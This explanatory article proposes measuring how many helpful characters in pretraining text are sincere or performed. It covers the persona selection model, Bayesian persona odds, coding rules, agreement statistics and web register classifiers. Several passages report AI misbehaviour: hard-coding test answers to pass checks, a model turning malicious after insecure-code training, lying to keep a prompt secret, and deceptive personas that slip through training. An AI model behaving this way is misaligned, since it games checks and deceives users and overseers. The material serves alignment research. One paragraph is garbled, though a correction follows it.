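# Measuring how many helpful characters in pretraining text are sincere and how many are performing

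## What is being measured and why the proportion might matter

Large language models learn to write by predicting text that people have written. Much of that text contains characters who help someone, such as a nurse in a novel, a stranger answering a question on a forum, or a salesman recommending a mattress. Some of them help because they care about the person, while others do it for pay, for approval, to make a sale or to deceive. An AI assistant such as Claude or ChatGPT begins as an imitation of characters like these, so knowing how many of the helpers in its training text were sincere and how many were performing might help predict how it will behave.

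### From web pages to an assistant

Automated programs first download billions of web pages in a process called a crawl. Developers then run a quality filter, which is a rule or program that selects the documents to keep, and they usually add books, code and other sources. The resulting collection is the pretraining corpus. During pretraining, the model receives the beginning of a document and predicts what comes next, and an optimisation procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the real continuation more probable. This produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. It will complete a half-written recipe, but it may follow a question with either an answer or five more questions, because the web also contains lists of questions.

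To predict text well, a language model has to keep track of the people in it. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) illustrates this with a story completed by the base model of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, but David secretly wants the job himself and writes a lukewarm reference. The plot depends on David's motive, so nobody could continue it sensibly from his words alone. A persona is a character, real or fictional, that a model has learned to imitate in this way.

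A base model can serve as a rough assistant if the developer formats the input as a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant" and lets the model write the Assistant's lines. Askell and colleagues did this in 2021 by placing fourteen sample conversations before the new request. Developers then post-train the model on many such dialogues to make it reliable in this role, reinforcing helpful, accurate answers and making harmful ones less likely. The Assistant, with a capital A, is the persona that post-training makes the model's default.

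One tool for studying this is a classifier, a program that sorts texts into categories, usually after training on labelled examples. Another is an LLM judge, a language model that receives a text with written rules and returns a label or score. Researchers can also examine a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Some patterns in these numbers correspond to topics or character traits.

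### The persona selection model

According to the theory that Marks and colleagues published in February 2026, a language model learns during pretraining to simulate many personas based on the real people, fictional characters and AI systems in its corpus. The theory also holds that post-training refines one of these personas, the Assistant, and that users mostly interact with that character. Marks and colleagues aimed to name the idea, state it more carefully and collect the evidence, and they don't claim it is original.

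In the formal statement of *the persona selection model*, a model comes out of pretraining with a distribution over personas, including rival hypotheses about whether the Assistant is helpful, rude or manipulative. Each post-training example pairs an input with an output, and serves as evidence about what sort of character would respond that way. It shifts weight toward the hypotheses that predicted the output and away from those that predicted something else. The result is still a distribution, so what a user writes can change which version of the Assistant responds.

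Marks and colleagues take their leading example from Betley and colleagues (2025), who trained a model to insert security flaws into code and found that it then expressed a desire to harm humans in unrelated conversations. Somebody who sabotages code unasked is probably malicious or subversive, or at least sarcastic, so on this account the training made all those characters more likely. When the user explicitly asks for insecure code, training on the same code no longer has this broad effect, because a well-meaning assistant would have written it too. The same reasoning applies to an assistant with confidential instructions, which can protect them by claiming not to know them or by saying that it can't share them. Both answers keep the secret, but Marks and colleagues expect training on the first to produce a character more willing to lie.

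*The persona selection model*, Anthropic's summary of the theory for general readers, leaves open how much of an assistant's behaviour the theory explains. It condenses the doubts into two questions: whether post-training also creates goals that belong to no persona, and whether the theory will still hold as developers do more post-training, which they did on a much larger scale in 2025. The longer text describes a scenario that would complicate counting characters. A system trained to maximise engagement might acquire a simple mechanism that switches personas until one of them keeps the user talking. The help would still be a kind of performance, even though no persona would be performing or have engagement as a goal.

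The paper also considers a strict version of the theory, in which post-training only reweights what the base model already contained, and judges it somewhat too strong. In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was given an unfinished user message in which a coin flip decides between a task the Assistant prefers and one it dislikes. It completed the message with the favourable side 88% of the time and the unfavourable side 1% of the time, even though it was writing the user's words. The base model typically put about 50% on each side across variants of the test. Post-training had therefore changed more than which character speaks the Assistant's lines.

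### The same words from different helpers

Take one line of dialogue: "Don't sign it yet. Let me read it through with you first."

Suppose the text continues, "She missed the last bus home over it and never brought it up again." The speaker is then a sincere helper, a character whose helping is best explained by concern for the person she helps. If the text continues, "The rival firm paid her forty pounds for every customer who switched," she is a performed helper, because something other than concern, in this case a commission, explains the help better. If the next sentence is only "They sat down at the kitchen table," and there is nothing more about her, she is an undetermined helper, because the text gives no usable evidence of motive.

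A method that uses only the helpful line will classify all of these speakers the same way. Any evidence that distinguishes them is in the surrounding text, which may show what the helper gives up, what they gain and what they do when nobody is watching. Pay alone doesn't show that a helper is performing, since many nurses care about their patients, and mixed cases like this need detailed coding rules.

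Undetermined helpers also limit how precise any reported proportion can be. If a coder labels 100 passages and finds 40 sincere, 10 performed and 50 undetermined, then 80% of the passages with evidence are sincere. The proportion across all 100 could be anywhere from 40%, if every undetermined helper is performing, to 90%, if every one is sincere. When the author of a fictional character never decided whether the character was sincere, there may be no correct label.

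The distinction matters because a performed helper's good behaviour depends on the reward. Someone who reads a contract only to earn a commission will stop reading it if the commission is taken away. According to a comment on *I'm bearish on personas for ASI safety* (ASI is artificial superintelligence), developers might reward AI outputs that suggest a persona who is "hollowly virtue signaling rather than authentically caring", and this flaw could become dangerous once the system held great power.

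### Why the starting odds could matter

If post-training works roughly like evidence about a character, Bayes' rule gives the size of each update:

odds after = odds before × (chance that a sincere helper gives this answer ÷ chance that a performed helper gives it)

Suppose the base model starts with odds of 4 to 1 that the Assistant is a sincere helper rather than a performing one. A training example asks for the capital of Peru and rewards the answer "Lima". Both kinds of helper would say Lima, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds stay at 4 to 1, even after a million such examples.

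Now add ten tests on which the two kinds differ, such as questions where the honest answer will disappoint the user. A sincere helper passes each test 98% of the time and a performer 70%. Every pass multiplies the odds by 0.98 ÷ 0.70, or 1.4. Ten passes multiply them by about 28.9, which takes 4 to 1 up to about 116 to 1. The same ten passes lead elsewhere from other starting points:

| Starting odds, sincere to performed | After examples both kinds would produce | After ten passed tests | Remaining chance of a performer |
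|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to 1 | 4 to 1 | 116 to 1 | 0.9% |
| 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 | 29 to 1 | 3.3% |
| 1 to 4 | 1 to 4 | 7 to 1 | 12% |

The odds in the top and bottom rows differ by a factor of 16, and it takes a little over eight additional tests to offset that difference. So evidence can outweigh the starting proportion, but only if it distinguishes sincere helpers from performing ones.

The figure of 116 to 1 is also on the high side, because it depends on the tests being independent and the performer being clumsy. Ten near-copies of one test provide little more evidence than a single test, which would give odds of 5.6 to 1. If the performer passes each test 97% of the time, the odds after the same ten tests are about 4.4 to 1.

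There is a serious argument that the proportion doesn't matter much. *the void* (nostalgebraist, 2025) described how little developers had specified the Assistant when they first asked base models to play it. In the comments on the essay, evhub proposed a toy model with one "good" and one "bad" persona. evhub guessed that extra pretraining text about misaligned AI might shift their relative weight by a couple of bits (two bits is a factor of four in the odds), but argued that post-training applies so many orders of magnitude more optimisation that it would swamp the shift.

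According to a reply in the LessWrong discussion of *the void*, many different characters, some of them deceptive, would produce no bad outputs during training, and the pretraining text affects which of those characters the model ends up with.

[Correction: the first clause of the paragraph above came out garbled. It should read: "A reply in the LessWrong discussion of *the void* points to a gap in this argument: many different characters, some of them deceptive, would produce no bad outputs during training, and the pretraining text affects which of those characters the model ends up with."]

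As in the Lima case, no amount of optimisation changes the odds where the two kinds of helper would answer the same way. Vivek Hebbar, another commenter, suspected that training is "extremely non-Bayesian" and thought the swamping argument reduces the worry by a factor of two at best. If Hebbar is right, the table can't be used to estimate the numbers in real training either.

Post-training can also shift the odds toward the performer. Sam Marks, later the first author of the persona selection paper, doubted in the same 2025 thread that changes to pretraining text would help much, partly because developers with limited oversight will probably reward some bad behaviour by accident. Marks gave the example of code that hard-codes the answers to its test cases. A helper who works for approval would plausibly do that more readily than one who cares whether the program runs. If the percentages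 above are reversed, so that the performer gives the rewarded answer 98% of the time and the sincere helper 70%, ten examples reduce the odds in favour of the sincere helper from 4 to 1 to about 1 to 7.

### Three proportions that are easy to confuse

The 4 to 1 ratio in the example describes a base model's expectations about one character, the Assistant. Counting web passages would give that ratio only under strong assumptions.

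A helper passage is a stretch of text in which one character helps another. The fraction of these passages whose helper is sincere is a property of the corpus, so it stays the same no matter which model is trained on it.

The share of a base model's helpful characters that are sincere depends on both the model and the prompt. An opening that resembles a help-desk chat will probably produce different helpers from one that resembles a children's story. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) uses the term "alignment prior" for a closely related concept: how likely a base model is to behave well or badly once a prompt has given it a persona to play.

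Some characters may shape the Assistant more than others, so each kind's influence may not match its share of the text. *Story Imprinting* (2026) reports that assistants absorb traits from the human characters they resemble. Suppose a corpus has 80 sincere helpers for every 20 performed ones, but the performers, mostly support agents, resemble the Assistant so closely that each has eight times the influence of a sincere helper. Sincere helpers would then outnumber performers 4 to 1 in the text but have only half their total influence on the Assistant. Research on Anthropic's *assistant axis*, a direction in a model's activations that marks Assistant-like character, found that base models already associate it with therapists, consultants and coaches. People in these jobs all help for a living, and we can't tell from their job titles whether they care.

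Measurements on a base model can miss what post-training later brings out. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) tested a model whose pretraining was meant to instil chosen values in a persona. At the end of pretraining, the model scored 52.1% on a test of those values and an ordinary model scored 49.3%, a difference that chance could explain. Most of the gap appeared only after post-training.

As of December 2026, no published study appears to report the proportion of sincere to performed helpers in a pretraining corpus. *Experiences Build Characters* (2026) scores training corpora for personality using features of style, such as the frequency of command-like sentences as a proxy for extraversion. That frequency may not distinguish a sincere helper from a performed one, since a friend and a con man can use commands equally often.

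*Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (Wu and Shi, 2026) studies the motives of whistleblowers in written scenarios. When people explained in their own words why an employee had reported colleagues or kept quiet, 8.5% to 16.3% of their answers, depending on the scenario, named a wish to harm or embarrass the colleagues. The language model Gemma 4 12B named such a wish in at most 1% of its completions. An LLM judge with the same bias would count too many helpers as sincere. But Wu and Shi also used a language model to code the written answers by an existing codebook, and the model's category shares correlated at 0.91 with those of the original human researchers. Labelling a stated motive seems to be much easier for a model than guessing an unstated one, and a judge would have to guess the motives of undetermined helpers.

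## Rules for coding a helper as sincere or performed

A codebook is the set of written rules that coders, whether people or language models, follow when they label text. Without one, two careful readers can report very different proportions of sincere helpers in the same corpus because they disagree about what counts as one helper or what shows a motive. No published codebook seems to cover sincere and performed helpers, but psychologists' research on helping and earlier projects that labelled characters in stories supply most of what such a codebook would need.

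### Choosing what to count

Suppose a tiny corpus consists of a novel, a forum thread and four product pages. In the novel, a sincere nurse helps people in 12 passages, and a nephew who wants an inheritance helps his aunt in 3. Each passage is 200 tokens long (tokens are the words and parts of words that a model reads). In the thread, five volunteers each write one sincere 100-token answer. One copywriter wrote all four product pages, each in the voice of a different invented adviser. Each page is a single 500-token sales passage.

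| Unit | Sincere | Performed | Share sincere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document, labelled by its main helper | 2 | 4 | 33% |
| Speaker, a real person addressing the reader | 5 | 1 | 83% |
| Character | 6 | 5 | 55% |
| Passage | 17 | 7 | 71% |
| Token | 2,900 | 2,600 | 53% |

All five figures are correct. Counting documents gives a novel the same weight as a product page and leaves out the nephew. Counting speakers leaves out fiction, since the novelist isn't one of the helpers. Counting characters treats the nurse's twelve acts as one. A model makes one prediction per token during pretraining, so counting tokens comes closest to measuring how much training each kind of helper supplies. However, it lets a few long sales pitches outweigh many short answers.

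Earlier projects chose different units for coding motives. *Examining the Motivations of Walt Disney Heroes and Villains* (Hahn, Aley and colleagues) used 734 film synopses to judge whether heroes and villains had altruistic or egoistic motives, which makes the character the natural unit. *Modeling Naive Psychology of Characters in Simple Commonsense Stories* (Rashkin, Bosselut and colleagues, 2018) used a much smaller unit, one character in one line of a story. Its 15,000 short stories yielded over 150,000 character-line pairs, and annotators recorded a motive for about 56,000 of them.

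The helper passage is a good compromise because it is short enough to label and allows a character's motive to change between chapters. If the coder also records the document, the speaker, the character and the length in tokens, an analyst can calculate all the other rows of the table. The codebook should also define where a passage starts and ends. For example, it could start where the need or the offer first appears and end where the help is complete or the recipient refuses it.

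Coders will often need to read beyond the passage. Rashkin and colleagues showed their annotators a line and the lines before it, so an annotator couldn't have known about a swindle revealed two lines later. A codebook can include two labels, one based on the text up to the end of the passage and one based on the whole document. Both are relevant to what a model learns. When the model predicts a swindler's kind words, its context doesn't yet include the exposure, but when it predicts the exposure, its context may include the kind words.

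### What counts as evidence of motive

In *Evidence for Altruism*, the psychologists Batson and Shaw (1991) define altruism as a motivational state whose ultimate goal is to increase another person's welfare. In egoism, the ultimate goal is to increase one's own. A goal is ultimate if the person wants it for itself and not as a means to something else. An altruist may therefore benefit from helping, if the benefit is a side effect. A comforting hug can be altruistic even though it involves no sacrifice, while a martyr's sacrifice may be egoistic if the ultimate goal is to be admired.

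A single helpful act fits several goals, which Batson and Shaw compare to "one equation with two unknowns". A coder should therefore look for moments when the helper can reach one goal without the other. In Batson and Shaw's example, Suzie becomes unusually attentive to her well-off colleague Frank shortly before a concert, and Frank can't tell whether she likes him or wants a ticket. Then her father sends her two tickets, and she walks past Frank to invite John. Frank can now infer that she wanted a ticket, because she no longer needed him to get one and chose to invite someone else.

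In a 1981 experiment by Batson and colleagues, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism*, students watched a recording of a woman called Elaine apparently receiving electric shocks, and could volunteer to take her place. The researchers raised some students' empathy by presenting Elaine's values as similar to their own. They also varied how easy it was to leave, so that some students could go home if they refused and others would have to keep watching. *The Development of Altruism with Special Reference to Human Relationships* reports that 64% of the students who saw Elaine as dissimilar helped when leaving was difficult, and 18% when it was easy. Among those who saw her as similar, the figures were 82% and 91%.

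A coder can use these percentages to estimate roughly how much each situation reveals, treating the high-empathy students as sincere helpers and the others as performers. Seeing someone help then multiplies the odds that they are sincere by about 1.3 (0.82 ÷ 0.64) if they couldn't easily leave, and by about 5 (0.91 ÷ 0.18) if they could. These numbers come from one laboratory situation and shouldn't be applied to novels, but help is probably stronger evidence of sincerity there too when the character could easily have left.

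Giving up under hardship is less informative than continuing. In a later version of the experiment, the researchers warned students that the shocks would be "clearly painful but not harmful", and even students who reported a good deal of empathy then helped in the pattern expected of egoists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a real wish to help can lose to a stronger wish to avoid pain. So continuing despite hardship should count toward sincerity, while stopping under severe hardship should not count either way.

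Another experiment tested whether people help because others might think badly of them. Students read notes from Janet, a lonely first-year student, and could volunteer to spend time with her. Some believed that nobody would find out if they refused. Students with high empathy offered more help than the others whether or not anyone would know.

Evidence in a text can take similar forms:

| Evidence | Toward sincere | Toward performed | Main weakness |
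|---|---|---|---|
| Narrated thoughts | "He hoped she would sleep tonight." | "He hoped she would remember this in her will." | A first-person narrator may be lying or mistaken |
| Later reveal | The anonymous donor was the neighbour | The adviser owned the fund he recommended | It may lie far outside the passage |
| Disclosed payment | The adviser recommends the option that pays her nothing | The reviewer earns a commission on each sale | The money may be a side effect |
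| Helping becomes costly | The helper carries on | The helper leaves over a small inconvenience | Severe costs also stop people who care |
| Nobody is watching | The helper carries on in secret | The helper stops when the boss leaves | Duty or habit can also produce unobserved help |

A character's behavior after helping can offer weak evidence of concern, as when the character returns to ask whether the medicine worked. Batson and Shaw note that someone seeking a reward may only need to be seen trying, whereas someone who wants another person's suffering to end needs the help to work and should be equally content if somebody else provides it. The evidence is weak because a person who only wants relief from the distress of watching also needs the help to work.

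### An order for decisions

Coders who consider these clues in different orders will reach different labels when the clues conflict. A fixed sequence reduces that problem:

1. **Decide whether anyone is helping.** Include the passage if a character does or offers something that the recipient could reasonably take as help. This wording lets in the con artist, who intends no benefit.
2. **Identify the helper.** Record the character, and record the author separately if the author is someone else.
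3. **Write down at least two goals the helper might have.** A coder who never considers the commission is unlikely to find it.
4. **Look for a stated or revealed motive.** A reliable narrator's account or a later reveal settles the label. The helper's own declaration doesn't, because liars make such declarations and honest people can misjudge their own motives.
5. **Look for a point where the goals separate.** The reward may disappear, the cost may rise, or the helper may be alone.
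6. **Check whether a gain depends on the help.** A commission counts toward "performed" if steps 4 and 5 produced no evidence of concern. A fixed salary counts toward neither label.
7. **Assign the label and copy out the words that decided it.** Evidence of concern alone gives "sincere", and evidence of another motive alone gives "performed". Separate evidence for both gives "mixed", and no usable evidence gives "undetermined".

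Warm language or a job title is never enough to decide the label. In Rashkin and colleagues' study, workers voted on whether a character was acting intentionally before other workers explained why. Separating these decisions makes disagreements easier to trace, since coders may disagree about whether any help occurred or only about its motive.

Some people help because a rule or principle requires it. A man may return a wallet because he believes that one returns wallets, with no particular feeling for its owner. Batson calls motivation by moral principle *principlism*, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that ordinary social norms and habits could also produce help that is neither altruistic nor egoistic. The man acts from something other than concern, so he is a performed helper by definition, although "performed" describes him poorly. Unlike a salesman, he would probably help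 without a reward. A "duty" subcode would let analysts report the proportion with and without people like him.

### Hard cases

A paid nurse who also cares about her patients can receive three different labels in one novel. Batson and Shaw hold that a single motive can't be both altruistic and egoistic, but that one person can have both motives at once. A passage where she stays unpaid with a frightened patient after her shift is sincere. A passage where the narrator says she takes an extra shift both for the rent and because the patient has nobody else is mixed. A passage that describes only a routine round is undetermined.

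The courteous call-centre worker is harder to code, because employers can require a show of concern. In *The Managed Heart*, a study of emotion at work first published in 1983, Hochschild (2012) recalls a pilot telling Delta Airlines recruits to "smile like you really mean it". Hochschild calls managing feelings for a wage "emotional labour" and distinguishes two forms. In surface acting, workers deceive others about what they feel without deceiving themselves, according to a passage quoted by The Marginalian (2024). In deep acting, they try to produce the feeling itself.

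Surface acting is performed help if the text reveals it, for instance when the worker mutes the line and swears. In deep acting, the worker summons a feeling for the job, but the feeling may be real, so a coder who asks only whether the worker feels concern will choose "sincere". Asking about the worker's ultimate goal gives a better answer. If the concern vanishes when the call ends, it served only the job and the help is performed. If the worker rings back after hours to check on the caller, that is evidence of a second motive, and the label should be "mixed". A transcript containing only polite phrases should be labelled "undetermined". Hochschild knew from months of interviews with flight attendants that resentment, boredom or an eagerness to serve might lie behind the same smile.

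A flatterer helps by telling people what they want to hear. Flattery is easier to identify when the truth would displease the listener, or when the helper also describes the listener's work to a third person. For example, a friend who praises a poem to the poet but mocks it to others is performing. Praise alone isn't enough to identify a flatterer, since it may be deserved.

Each passage needs two labels, one based on the text so far and one based on the whole text. For example, the early chapters of a story about a con artist may contain only kindness and convincing displays of sacrifice, so the first label is "undetermined" or even "sincere". The second is "performed", because the con is later exposed. Keeping both labels makes it possible to measure how often apparent sincerity in the corpus turns out to be false.

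Sarcasm mostly complicates the first decision, whether a remark counts as help. "Brilliant, now try it with the plug in" may be a joke at the user's expense or correct advice from someone who then spends two hours fixing the machine. The remark on its own may not qualify as help. If it does, the two hours are better evidence of the speaker's motive than the tone.

An author can be sincere while the character isn't. For example, a charity might write out a fraudulent phone call to teach pensioners how the fraud works. The caller is a performed helper, and the charity's explanation afterwards is a separate passage in which the charity is the helper. Conversely, a copywriter might invent a devoted grandmother to sell soup, and she may be sincere within the story even though the copywriter is selling. The codebook should label the author and the character separately, because a combined label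 would hide which of them is sincere.

### Why two labels are not enough

In the earlier example of 100 passages, 50 undetermined helpers left the sincere share anywhere from 40% to 90%. Allowing only the codes "sincere" and "performed" hides that range. Two trusting coders would code all 50 as sincere and report 90%, while two suspicious coders would code them all as performed and report 40%. Checking agreement within either pair would not reveal the problem, because each pair agrees perfectly.

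Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, analyse this loss of information by comparing forced choice, in which a rater must pick one option, with a method that lets the rater select every reasonable option. When both "yes" and "no" are reasonable, a forced "yes" looks identical to a confident one. They prove that even if raters make no careless errors, nobody can recover the fuller judgments from the forced answers unless the options cover every case, which adding "maybe" can achieve. In their simulations, one rating per item with complete options worked as well for selecting LLM judges as three ratings per item without them. Forced choices also led to underestimates of how common a property was.

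Coders use "mixed" and "undetermined" instead of a single "unclear" label because the two are different findings. "Mixed" means the text contains evidence of both motives, and reading more of it may not change that. "Undetermined" means the evidence is missing, though another chapter might supply it. Tired coders may use "undetermined" to avoid work. Requiring them to list the goals they considered makes this harder, and comparing how often each coder uses the label will reveal some of the misuse.

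### Measuring agreement between coders

Suppose two coders label the same 200 passages and, for simplicity, can choose only "sincere" or "performed". Both choose "sincere" for 145 and "performed" for 25. They disagree on the other 30, and each coder chooses "sincere" for 15 of those. They agree on 170 passages (85%), and each labels 160 (80%) sincere.

Much of that agreement could occur by chance. Two people who ignored the text and said "sincere" 80% of the time would both say it 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time and both say "performed" 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time. Chance agreement is therefore 68%. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining distance to perfect agreement the coders covered:

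kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.85 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.53

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. With the same 85% agreement, kappa would be 0.70 if each coder called half the passages sincere, but only 0.17 if each called 90% sincere. Agreement is usually lower on the rarer label. In the example, when one coder says "sincere", the other agrees 91% of the time, but when one says "performed", the other agrees 62.5% of the time.

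Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead, and it also works with more than two coders or with missing labels:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

The coders disagree on 15% of passages. Their 400 labels are 320 "sincere" and 80 "performed", so two labels drawn at random from all 400 differ about 32.1% of the time. Alpha is 1 − 0.15 ÷ 0.321, again about 0.53.

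In practice, coding motives has produced lower values. Rashkin and colleagues report 77% agreement and an alpha of about 0.30 for five broad categories of motive. For 19 narrower ones, agreement rose to 91% while alpha fell to 0.24. Most narrow motives are absent from most lines, so annotators easily agree that they are absent. Rashkin and colleagues note that such skewed categories inflate raw agreement and deflate alpha. Reporting only the 91% would make an audit look far more reliable than it was.

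Low agreement can come from real differences in judgment as well as from carelessness. In *ARGUS* (2026), annotators judged whether online comments were stories, and their overall multi-coder kappa was 0.40. When the researchers grouped annotators who tended to agree with each other, kappa rose to 0.50 in one group and 0.61 in the other. Part of that rise is automatic, because the researchers used agreement to form the groups. Still, coders of helpers could plausibly divide in the same way, with some treating any commission as decisive and others excusing it.

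*CASPER in the Machine* (2026) shows how much work more careful labelling takes. Two annotators trained in a literary theory of character labelled each story, and a third chose the label when they disagreed, which produced 800 final labels for 100 stories. A third reader ensures that every passage gets a final label, but researchers should also keep the original labels, since they show where the rules failed. Coders can also agree and still be wrong, and correcting for their errors requires a separate procedure.

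### Whether text can reveal motive at all

A sceptic can reasonably object that these rules measure only appearances. Motives are private, people misjudge their own, and readers are poor at detecting lies. A coder with one forum post has much less evidence than Batson's team, which could control who was watching and who could leave. Yet even after four decades of such experiments, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers the case for human altruism inconclusive. For example, a participant who believed that God punishes selfishness would have felt watched even when alone.

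Coders don't need to know a helper's hidden motives, because a model trained on text can learn only from cues in the text. If a volunteer on a forum secretly wanted admiration and nothing in the corpus reflects it, that desire can't shape the model's persona. The study therefore estimates how often text presents helpers as sincere, not how often the people behind the text were sincere.

A model may find cues that coders miss. Suppose one account posts the same warm recommendation in 300 threads. A coder who reads one thread will label the helper undetermined, but a model trained on all 300 might learn that this wording goes with selling. Researchers could estimate how often coders miss such cues by showing them the other posts from the same accounts for a random subset of passages and counting how many labels change.

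## Genre classifiers for web text

A team of coders can label a few thousand passages, but a pretraining corpus contains billions of pages. Genre classifiers take little enough computation to run on all of them. They can estimate how much of a corpus is forum discussion, instructions, advertising or news. Sincere and performed helpers probably appear in these genres at different rates, though the classifiers can't detect a helper's motive. Linguists call a kind of text defined by its situation and purpose a register, while computer scientists more often call it a genre. Research on classifiers uses the two words almost interchangeably.

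### How a register classifier works

Early classifiers did badly on the open web because researchers chose the genres first and then collected pages to match, which left out the many pages that fit no tidy category. For the Corpus of Online Registers of English (CORE), researchers instead gathered nearly 48,000 pages through near-random Google searches and developed categories to cover what they found. *Automatic register identification for the open web using multilingual deep learning* (Henriksson, Myntti and colleagues, 2024) extended this work to 16 languages and 72,504 hand-labelled pages.

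Their version of the scheme has 25 classes, of which 9 are main registers and 16 are subregisters. For example, "recipe" is a subregister of how-to or instructions, and "description with intent to sell" is a subregister of informational persuasion. A page that fits a main register but none of its subregisters gets only the main label. A page can also have several labels. One Swedish food blog in the collection opens with the story of a breakfast before a berry-picking trip and ends with the recipe, so it is both a narrative blog and a recipe.

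Henriksson and colleagues built the classifier by taking XLM-RoBERTa, a language model already trained on web text in 100 languages, and fine-tuning it on the labelled pages. They turned each page's labels into a row of 25 ones and zeros, with a one for every class that applied. A page with a subregister also got a one for the main register it belongs to. They used 70% of the pages for training, 10% for choosing settings and 20% for testing.

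The finished classifier gives each new page a separate score between 0 and 1 for each class, and the page gets every label whose score passes a threshold. For example, a page that scores 0.71 for instructions, 0.45 for narrative and 0.38 for informational persuasion would get the first two labels at a threshold of 0.4, only the first at 0.5, and all three at 0.35. The choice of threshold therefore affects how many pages appear to mix genres. The English figures below use 0.4, which Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues describe as optimised for English in *Register Always Matters* (2025).

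### How accurate the labels are

Researchers usually report accuracy as an F1 score, which accounts for both wrongly applied labels and missed ones. Suppose 90 pages in a test set are instructions, and the classifier gives that label to 100 pages, 70 of them correctly. Its precision is 70% (70 of 100) and its recall is 78% (70 of 90). F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, about 74% here. A micro F1 score pools the decisions for all classes, so common classes influence it most.

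The multilingual classifier had an average micro F1 of 77% across the five languages in its training data, and 72% on English. A version trained only on English reached 74%.

Much of the remaining error seems to come from pages whose genre is unclear. Larger models and longer inputs barely improved the scores. Henriksson and colleagues then used an automatic tool to identify pages with doubtful labels, 24% of the total. A classifier trained and tested on the rest scored 91%, while one trained on everything scored only 42% on the doubtful pages. This gap somewhat exaggerates the problem, because the tool selects pages where a classifier's predictions strongly disagree with the human labels. But people disagreed about these genres too. Four crowd workers labelled each page in the original English collection, and at least three agreed on only 69% of the pages.

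The classifier is also weak in the genres that matter most for counting helpers. It scores below average on instructions and opinion. It also had relatively few English sales pages to learn from, and many of the performed helpers are probably on such pages. The shortage arose because Google searches returned fewer commercial pages than Common Crawl, the public web archive from which most pretraining text comes. According to *Beyond the English Web* (2021), informational persuasion is relatively infrequent in the English collection but among the four most common registers in the Finnish, French and Swedish ones.

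Another scheme, X-GENRE, has only nine categories, including separate ones for instruction, forum and promotion. *The Growing Gains and Pains of Iterative Web Corpora Crawling* (2026) reports an F1 of 85% for the X-GENRE classifier on a benchmark of European languages. But when Henriksson and colleagues converted their labels to X-GENRE's nine, their average score stayed at 77%. The higher score is probably due more to different test pages than to better categories.

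### What English web text contains

Burchell, de Gibert and colleagues (2025), in *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)*, applied the CORE-based classifier to HPLT v2, a multilingual web corpus of about 8 trillion tokens. The labelling took about 36,700 hours of processing on GPUs, the chips that also train language models. The English pages divide as follows:

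| Register | Typical content | Share of English pages |
|---|---|---|
| Informational description | Wikis, information sites | 27.1% |
| Narrative | News, blogs | 18.1% |
| Informational persuasion | Advertisements, commercial sites | 10.8% |
| Interactive discussion | Discussion forums | 6.5% |
| Opinion | Reviews, opinion blogs, sermons | 5.4% |
| Machine translation | Automatically translated pages | 3.3% |
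| How-to or instructions | Recipes, instructions | 1.8% |
| Lyrical | Song lyrics, poems | 0.5% |
| Spoken | Interviews, speeches | 0.2% |
| Several labels | | 23.6% |
| No label | | 2.5% |

The 1.8% figure for instructions understates how much of the web offers help. The scheme classes advice as opinion and FAQs as informational description, and some instructions are on pages with several labels. Burchell and colleagues also set their text-extraction tool to leave out comments, where readers often help each other, so HPLT v2 probably contains less of this help than the original pages did.

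Twice as many pages carry only the persuasion label as carry only the opinion label, but Myntti and colleagues found almost the same number of tokens in each category, about 421 billion for persuasion and 416 billion for opinion, so opinion pages are probably longer. The comparison is rough because the two counts use differently cleaned versions of the corpus and may treat pages with several labels differently.

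Myntti and colleagues mainly studied whether register affects what a model can do. They trained a series of small models (1.7 billion parameters), most of which saw text from only one register, on up to 100 billion tokens each and tested them on nine benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. A model trained on the natural mix of registers beat every single-register model. Among the single registers, instructions and descriptions of things or people gave some of the best results, and opinion surprisingly came fourth. Informational persuasion was among the worst. Narrative text helped with questions about social situations but not with science.

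Combining the strongest registers greatly improved benchmark scores, but adding discussion forums to the combination lowered them. None of the benchmarks measured how a model treats people, so the study doesn't show that register affects an assistant's character. It still gives developers a reason to remove both advertising and forums. That would remove many likely performers and many likely volunteers, so the effect on the proportion of helpful characters who are sincere is hard to guess.

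The next release of the corpus is larger, at about 30 trillion tokens, but is less informative about English genres. For *HPLT 3.0*, Oepen, Arefev and colleagues (2025) updated and retrained the classifier and labelled 104 languages. Narrative is the most common register in most of them, but in several large European languages informational persuasion is as common or more common. In French, for example, 32% of pages are persuasion and 25% are narrative. The most frequent subregisters also changed, from narrative blogs and encyclopedia articles in HPLT v2 to news reports and descriptions with intent to sell.

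Oepen and colleagues suggest that more thorough removal of duplicate pages explains the change in blogs and encyclopedia articles. They didn't apply this process to English, and the only register figure they give for English is that descriptions of a thing or person make up 33% of a random sample. The HPLT v2 table is therefore still the fuller account of English.

### Topics and formats

*Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) presents WebOrganizer, a system that gives every page one of 24 topic labels, such as health or travel, and one of 24 format labels, such as tutorial or product page. The two sets overlap very little, so knowing a page's topic usually reveals little about its format. A page about back pain, for example, could be a nurse's reply on a forum or an advertisement for a mattress.

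Llama 3.1, a language model with 405 billion parameters, provided the labels that the system learned from. The researchers gave the model each page's text and web address, along with descriptions of the 24 choices, each marked with a letter. They recorded the probability it gave to each letter to preserve its uncertainty. They shuffled the choices for every page so that their order wouldn't bias the answers.

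Running such a model over a whole corpus would take an enormous amount of compute, so Wettig and colleagues trained a classifier with 140 million parameters to reproduce its answers, a technique called distillation. It learned first from a million labels produced by an 8-billion-parameter model, which needs less compute, and then from 80,000 produced by the large model. They ran the classifier on a cleaned 200-billion-token sample of Common Crawl.

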